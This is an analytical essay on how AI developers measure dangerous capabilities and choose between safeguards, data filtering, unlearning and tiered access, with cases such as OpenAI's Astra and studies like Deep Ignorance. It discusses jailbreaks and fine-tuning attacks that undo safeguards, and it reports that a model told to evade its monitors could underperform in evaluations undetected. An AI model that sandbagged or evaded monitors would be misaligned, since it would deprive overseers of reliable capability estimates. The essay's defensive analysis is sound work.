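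Matching the test budget to the attacker also requires defining the attacker, which the thresholds often do. Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes for novel chemical and biological weapons, and people with a basic technical background for known ones. A tester who gave the model one prompt and no tools would underestimate what either group could do with it. The error would be far larger for the well-funded team, which could pay for weeks of agent runs and its own fine-tuning.

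### What the current rules require

Of the three large developers compared here, OpenAI has published the most specific rules on elicitation. It tests a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", using the highest-capability settings and "the best presently-available scaffolds", to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could extract. It treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to account for this uncertainty, but sets no numerical margin.

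OpenAI's rules also tie the amount of testing to expected access, for example by including fine-tuning when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. This is sensible for ordinary users of a hosted model, but someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them too. Testing based only on planned access would therefore underestimate the hazard in the bottom row of the hazard table.

OpenAI may reassess an existing model after an update with an unexpectedly large gain, or after a change in how it offers the model, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features. If OpenAI can't overcome sandbagging, one option is to use a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it.

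These rules date from April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described evaluating both the model and its safeguards during research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The hazard estimate needs separate evaluations of the model and its safeguards, since a single score for the protected product can't supply both $b$ and $s$.

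Anthropic has moved the other way, from detailed rules towards published arguments. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 let it keep a model on its lighter safety standard if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, has no specific rule on elicitation and does not explicitly require testing without safeguards. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, and every three to six months it must describe its capability tests and the effectiveness of its safeguards in a Risk Report.

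Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. The policy leaves much to Anthropic's discretion. Anthropic used helpful-only models for Mythos 5, but a reader of the policy couldn't have known in advance that it would. This flexibility is useful because a rule that names a particular elicitation method can go out of date within months.

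METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with six other companies' policies that also cover elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart note that the framework's first version explicitly discussed a safety buffer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates version 3.0 to September 22, 2025. Future AGI (2026), on a software vendor's blog, reports that Google DeepMind has since added "Tracked Capability Levels" to give a signal before a model reaches a critical level. If so, these levels serve as a margin. But the post also credits Anthropic with detailed commitments that Anthropic has since dropped, so it is weak evidence of any company's current rules.

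The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimize underestimation of the model's capabilities and deception by the model, and match the abilities of likely attackers as well as the model's expected use. Suitable measures include fine-tuning the model and changing its computing budget, rate limits, scaffold, tools and prompts. Matching an attacker who can remove the model's refusals would mean testing the model without refusals.

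The Code's elicitation requirements therefore go further than Anthropic's voluntary policy and roughly match OpenAI's. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must also set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how they use them. METR (2025) hosts a framework document based on the Code that adds trigger points for lighter and fuller evaluations throughout development, along with "appropriate safety margins". Developers have to justify the size of those margins. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic cover their legal obligations in separate documents, so their voluntary policies don't fully describe what they must do.

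### Whether large margins are worth their cost

Adding a large margin for capability gains can lead a developer to restrict a model over gains that never occur. More computing time made almost no difference on HealthBench, and OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss barely improved its hacking. A developer that assumed a large gain in either case would have restricted a model for no benefit. CSIS also warns against overly restricting models that are good at cybersecurity, because defenders need them too. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a false alarm at that level could be very disruptive.

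Competition adds to the objection. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A wide margin at a careful company might do little to reduce total risk if a rival releases a similar model with fewer safeguards.

These are good arguments against a single large margin for every model, but the gains themselves aren't merely speculative. Developers and outside testers have measured many of them, some within weeks of a model's release. A developer also doesn't need to be confident that a gain will come. If acting early costs $C$, and missing a dangerous gain would cost $H$, then acting early is worthwhile when the chance $p$ of such a gain before the next test satisfies:

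$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If the harm would be 50 times as great as the burden of the precaution, a 2% chance is enough to justify the precaution. The estimate of $p$ will be rough, but leaving out the margin amounts to assuming that $p$ is close to zero.

The precaution may be more testing, tighter monitoring, or safeguards that the developer can later relax, rather than withholding the model, and all of these reduce $C$. OpenAI acted on a possibility in its handling of Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capability in the model. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level "with the right tools and access". If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have lost more than three weeks of preparation.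 But one correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms are false, and developers have published too few to estimate the rate.

For a hosted model, a moderate margin with frequent retests is better than a very large margin that nobody revisits, provided the developer can tighten access quickly. Published weights need a much larger margin, because the developer has only one chance to get $s$ right and $b$ is already 100%.

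## Choosing between stronger safeguards and capability limits

When a hazard estimate is too high, the developer has to choose between strengthening safeguards, which lowers $b$, the chance that an attacker gets through, and limiting capabilities, which lowers $s$, the model's success rate once an attacker has got through. A developer that has traced a dangerous result to its cause knows which of the two was higher than expected, and should usually lower that one first.

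### When a bypass reached an existing skill

If the developer had already measured the skill, it only needs to strengthen its safeguards. It can improve its classifiers, change who gets access, or monitor users more closely.

Classifiers are usually the quickest to repair because the developer can replace them without retraining the model. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier less than three weeks after its suspension, but the new classifier produced more false alarms. Anthropic can also widen or narrow the safety margin.

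No margin can separate legitimate requests from malicious ones when the two are identical. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, may ask for an exploit in the same words as a criminal. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and on whose authority, which a classifier can't reliably tell from the request. It therefore expects Fable 5 to block penetration testing and similar professional work until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to only known good actors. Defenders also regularly do some things that Anthropic prohibits outright, such as evading antivirus software.

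Access rules supply the missing context, but they create paperwork and delays for legitimate users. They also shut out people who would use the model well but can't prove it. Monitoring can catch an attack split across harmless-looking requests, though often only after the model has answered some of them. Users also lose some privacy when they are monitored.

### When elicitation raised the skill

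If a better setup raised the score and no safeguard was involved, the developer can limit the model's tools or compute, narrow access, retest more often, or build a model that lacks the ability.

A limit on compute can work well against long tasks. A limit of 10 million tokens, for example, would have kept every model from finishing AISI's simulated network attack. But an attacker might continue the work in a new session or a second account, and the same limit would cut off an engineer's overnight coding run. Limits on tools are weaker because, even if a developer switches off its own browser or coding agent, customers who reach the model through an API can attach their own scaffold, as XBOW did.

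Narrower access helps against both bypasses and better setups because fewer people can try them. Retesting doesn't burden users, but it only helps the developer decide when to use another remedy.

The table compares the options. The speeds are rough judgments, since nobody has measured them systematically.

| Remedy | Cost to legitimate users | Speed of change | After theft or release of the weights |
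|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | False alarms | Days to weeks | No protection |
| Access rules | Identity checks, delay, exclusion | Hours to weeks | No protection |
| Monitoring | Less privacy, interrupted work | Days to weeks | No protection |
| Limits on tools and compute | Long or complex jobs fail | Minutes to days | No protection |
| Retesting | None directly | Days to weeks | Can reveal a problem but not fix it |
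| Unlearning | Possible damage to related knowledge | Days to weeks | Usually cheap to undo |
| Filtering training data | Loss of the subject, including its defensive uses | Months, because training starts again | Some protection, depending on the attacker's data |
| Withholding the model | Loss of the whole model | Hours | No protection |

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to make dangerous later if its training data left out a dangerous subject. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats.

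The filter had two stages. A language model built a word list by extracting key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether the text was about the subject. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. The strictest version left out the classifier and dropped every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

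The researchers measured the result with WMDP's biology questions, after dealing with a flaw that lets someone get 46% right by always picking the longest answer. The filtered models scored about as well as chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier protections had typically failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a harmful subject.

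The filter failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because, although they lacked the facts, they could still use those in the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from doing this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

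O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that draws on dozens of papers, where a novice may need the model to work out what the papers mean together.

Ten thousand steps of training also costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable training text. The text is harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. The filter's protection therefore depends mostly on how hard the missing data is to obtain.

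Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the data is easy to obtain. They trained protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences, without viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on others, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost at most about $80 and used less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training.

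The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. It also excludes the work of finding and preparing the data. The tests measured prediction, which is far from the ability to cause harm. More encouragingly, leaving out some families of viruses mainly affected predictions for those families, so the models didn't easily infer the missing material from the rest. Controlling access to the most dangerous sequences might therefore help even where filtering a model's training data doesn't.

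Filtering can also be more precise than dropping whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, removing individual words and passages about it and keeping the rest of each document. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. Token-level filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, which is closely related to medicine, but had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

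The 7,000 figure doesn't measure how hard the filter is to undo. To measure this, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. Undoing the precise filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many as RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found document filtering more than ten times as durable as the methods they compared it with. The studies used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of recovery, any of which could explain why their results differ. Both found filtering harder to undo than unlearning, but how much harder remains uncertain.

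### Knowledge removed or only hidden

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model. But a model that no longer answers questions about a subject may still contain knowledge of it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to test whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. For example, if a model has been trained to forget 1,000 unrelated facts, an attacker fine-tunes it on 800 of them and asks about the other 200. Nobody could guess the 200 from the 800, so if the model now answers correctly, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. With the unlearning methods of the time, this kind of test recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

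Another attack from that period needed even less. Fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples after RMU restored most of its hazardous abilities, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

Newer methods still seem mostly to hide knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that cut a small model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hacking only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusal. On another model, accuracy on the hacking questions fell substantially, but so did general knowledge.

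A model can also retain hazardous knowledge when its answers show almost none of it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), three unlearning methods reduced the hazardous biology score of the model's answers to nearly zero, but a decoder that read the model's internal activity still recovered substantial sensitive content.

*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang et al., 2026) planted invented personal details in a model's weights and tested whether twenty published methods could remove them. None demonstrably did. Some left the details easy to extract, and others made the model unusable. The only approach that passed the test corrupts the input instead of editing the weights, so anyone with the weights could skip that step.

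A date of birth is much simpler than a hazardous skill, so these results don't translate directly. If anything, the test should have been easy, because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts added to a model after its main training are easier to unlearn than facts learned during it.

The usual tests can also miss the damage unlearning does to a model's other knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes that WMDP checks for this damage with a broad general-knowledge exam that has few questions on neighbouring subjects. A method could ruin a model's knowledge of ordinary microbiology and barely change that score. Until a developer has tried to recover the unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning, it should count unlearning as a safeguard that lowers $b$ and leave its estimate of $s$ unchanged.

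A newer approach, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), confines knowledge of a subject to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can cut that part out. One training run then produces a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This would make capability limits much less of a burden on legitimate specialists, but the approach has so far been tested only on models of up to about 5 billion parameters.

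### GPT-6 Astra's tiered access

OpenAI also separated trusted users from everyone else when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it left the model's dangerous cyberattack skills in place. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file.

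OpenAI describes helping defenders find and fix such flaws as central to its safety approach. It also has a commercial reason to keep the skill, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. Removing the skill would probably have been difficult anyway. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but much of Astra's hacking skill is probably the same programming ability that its other customers pay for.

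OpenAI therefore restricted who can use the skill. A small group of "alpha testers" got full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. Fortune reports that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Other approved defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the general release allows defensive work such as secure code review and blocks the creation of exploits.

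OpenAI had set up these tiers in August for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced hacking requests:

| Version | Who can use it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | General users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer safeguards | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
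| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference on these requests, because the model itself refused nearly all of them. OpenAI had to train another version to serve the most specialised defenders. This makes the Red tier a more serious target for theft, since GPT-5.6-Cyber no longer refuses most of these requests. The completion rate measures willingness rather than skill, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting software flaws.

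Daybreak's users have to verify their identity, accept legal restrictions and work under monitoring. From September 1, individual users also needed hardware security keys, which make it harder to take over an approved account. How well these rules work depends on how well OpenAI judges applicants, which outsiders can't check while the names are secret.

The tiers also depend on keeping general users away from the restricted skill. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak attempts for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The requests Astra didn't refuse still had to get past the classifiers. But OpenAI chose the jailbreaks in the set, so a new jailbreak could succeed more often, and bypassing Astra's safeguards would give an attacker more capability than bypassing Sol's.

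The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might stop long tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. It also monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for unauthorised actions by the model, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that when testers told Astra to evade these monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. If a future model did this unprompted, retesting would also become less reliable.

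### Why open weights rule out tiers

Astra's tiers work because customers use the model on computers that OpenAI controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can strip the safeguards and run the model on their own machine, where the developer can't check identities, read logs or close accounts. The developer also can't reliably limit the weights to defenders, because any recipient could pass on a copy.

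That leaves the developer to decide what to put in the weights and whether to publish them. It has to make both decisions before release, after measuring $s$ under serious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. If the result is too close to a danger threshold, the developer can filter the training data and retrain, or keep the model on its own servers.

Someone who steals the model can also use it without the access tiers. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra and isolated its development more strictly, which protects the access rules as well as the company's property.

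Tiers on one company's model also can't keep a skill scarce for long. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If Astra's skills spread at that pace, restricting them gives defenders limited time to repair their systems. That time is still valuable, because software flaws fixed by then are much less useful to attackers who gain the skills later.

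### What each choice risks

Safeguards let defenders keep using the capability, and the developer can relax or tighten them as it learns more. But a universal jailbreak can defeat all of them at once. A capability limit still helps in that case, because the jailbroken model is weaker.

In an invented example, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, and the model succeeds at a dangerous task 40% of the time. The attacker's overall chance of success is therefore 2%, ignoring the jailbreak tax for simplicity. The developer can add either a classifier that cuts the chance of a bypass to 1% or a filter that cuts the model's success rate to 20%, but not both.

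| | Ordinary conditions | Universal jailbreak in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | 0.4% | 40% |
| Filtered training data | 1% | 20% |

The classifier is better in ordinary conditions and the filter is better after a universal jailbreak. If $q$ is the chance that such a jailbreak is in circulation, the two choices carry equal risk when:

$$0.4(1-q) + 40q = 1(1-q) + 20q$$

This gives a $q$ of about 3%. Above that, the filter is safer. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how likely a complete failure is, and developers have little evidence for estimating a chance that small.

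The example overstates the filter's protection in two ways. An attacker might supply the missing information in the prompt, which would bring the success rate back towards 40%. If the weights leaked, an attacker with suitable data could also retrain the model. Filtering is therefore most useful when the missing information is hard to find, and removing facts available in any university library gives little protection.

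The example also leaves out what legitimate users lose, which depends heavily on the subject. Few people need detailed help with making a virus more dangerous, so legitimate users lose little when that knowledge is removed. But nearly every software company needs to find flaws in its own code, and a model that can't help with this leaves those flaws for attackers to find with other tools. Filtering is therefore the better choice for knowledge about making viruses more dangerous, while safeguards with tiered access are better for knowledge about finding software flaws.

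A developer that hosts its model can combine safeguards with capability limits. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering dangerous knowledge out of the model and keeping it in a separate database that only trusted users can search. This relies on the model's ability to use supplied text, which is a weakness in an open model but here lets the developer control who can access the knowledge.

Neither stronger safeguards nor capability limits fully protect the wider world. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* reports that the outputs of a well-guarded model can still help train another model to do harmful tasks.

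### From measured cause to remedy

The right remedy depends on both the measured cause and whether the developer will keep control of the weights.

| What the tests show | Hosted model | Weights not yet published |
|---|---|---|
| A bypass reached skill the developer had already measured | Repair classifiers, tighten access, monitor more closely | Ignore the safeguards and decide on the refusal-free score |
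| A better setup raised the score | Retest with that setup; limit compute or narrow access if the score is too high | Retest with fine-tuning; filter and retrain, or don't publish, if the score is too high |
| The result needed both a bypass and a better setup | Repair the safeguards first because it is quicker, then retest | Measure the refusal-free score with the better setup |
| Weaker public models do equally well | Repair the safeguards at an ordinary pace | Check harder tasks before concluding that release adds little |
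| The skill is dangerous but valuable to defenders | Tiered access | Don't publish |
| The knowledge is dangerous and has few legitimate uses | Safeguards now, filtering in the next model | Filter and retrain, then test with fine-tuning and supplied documents |
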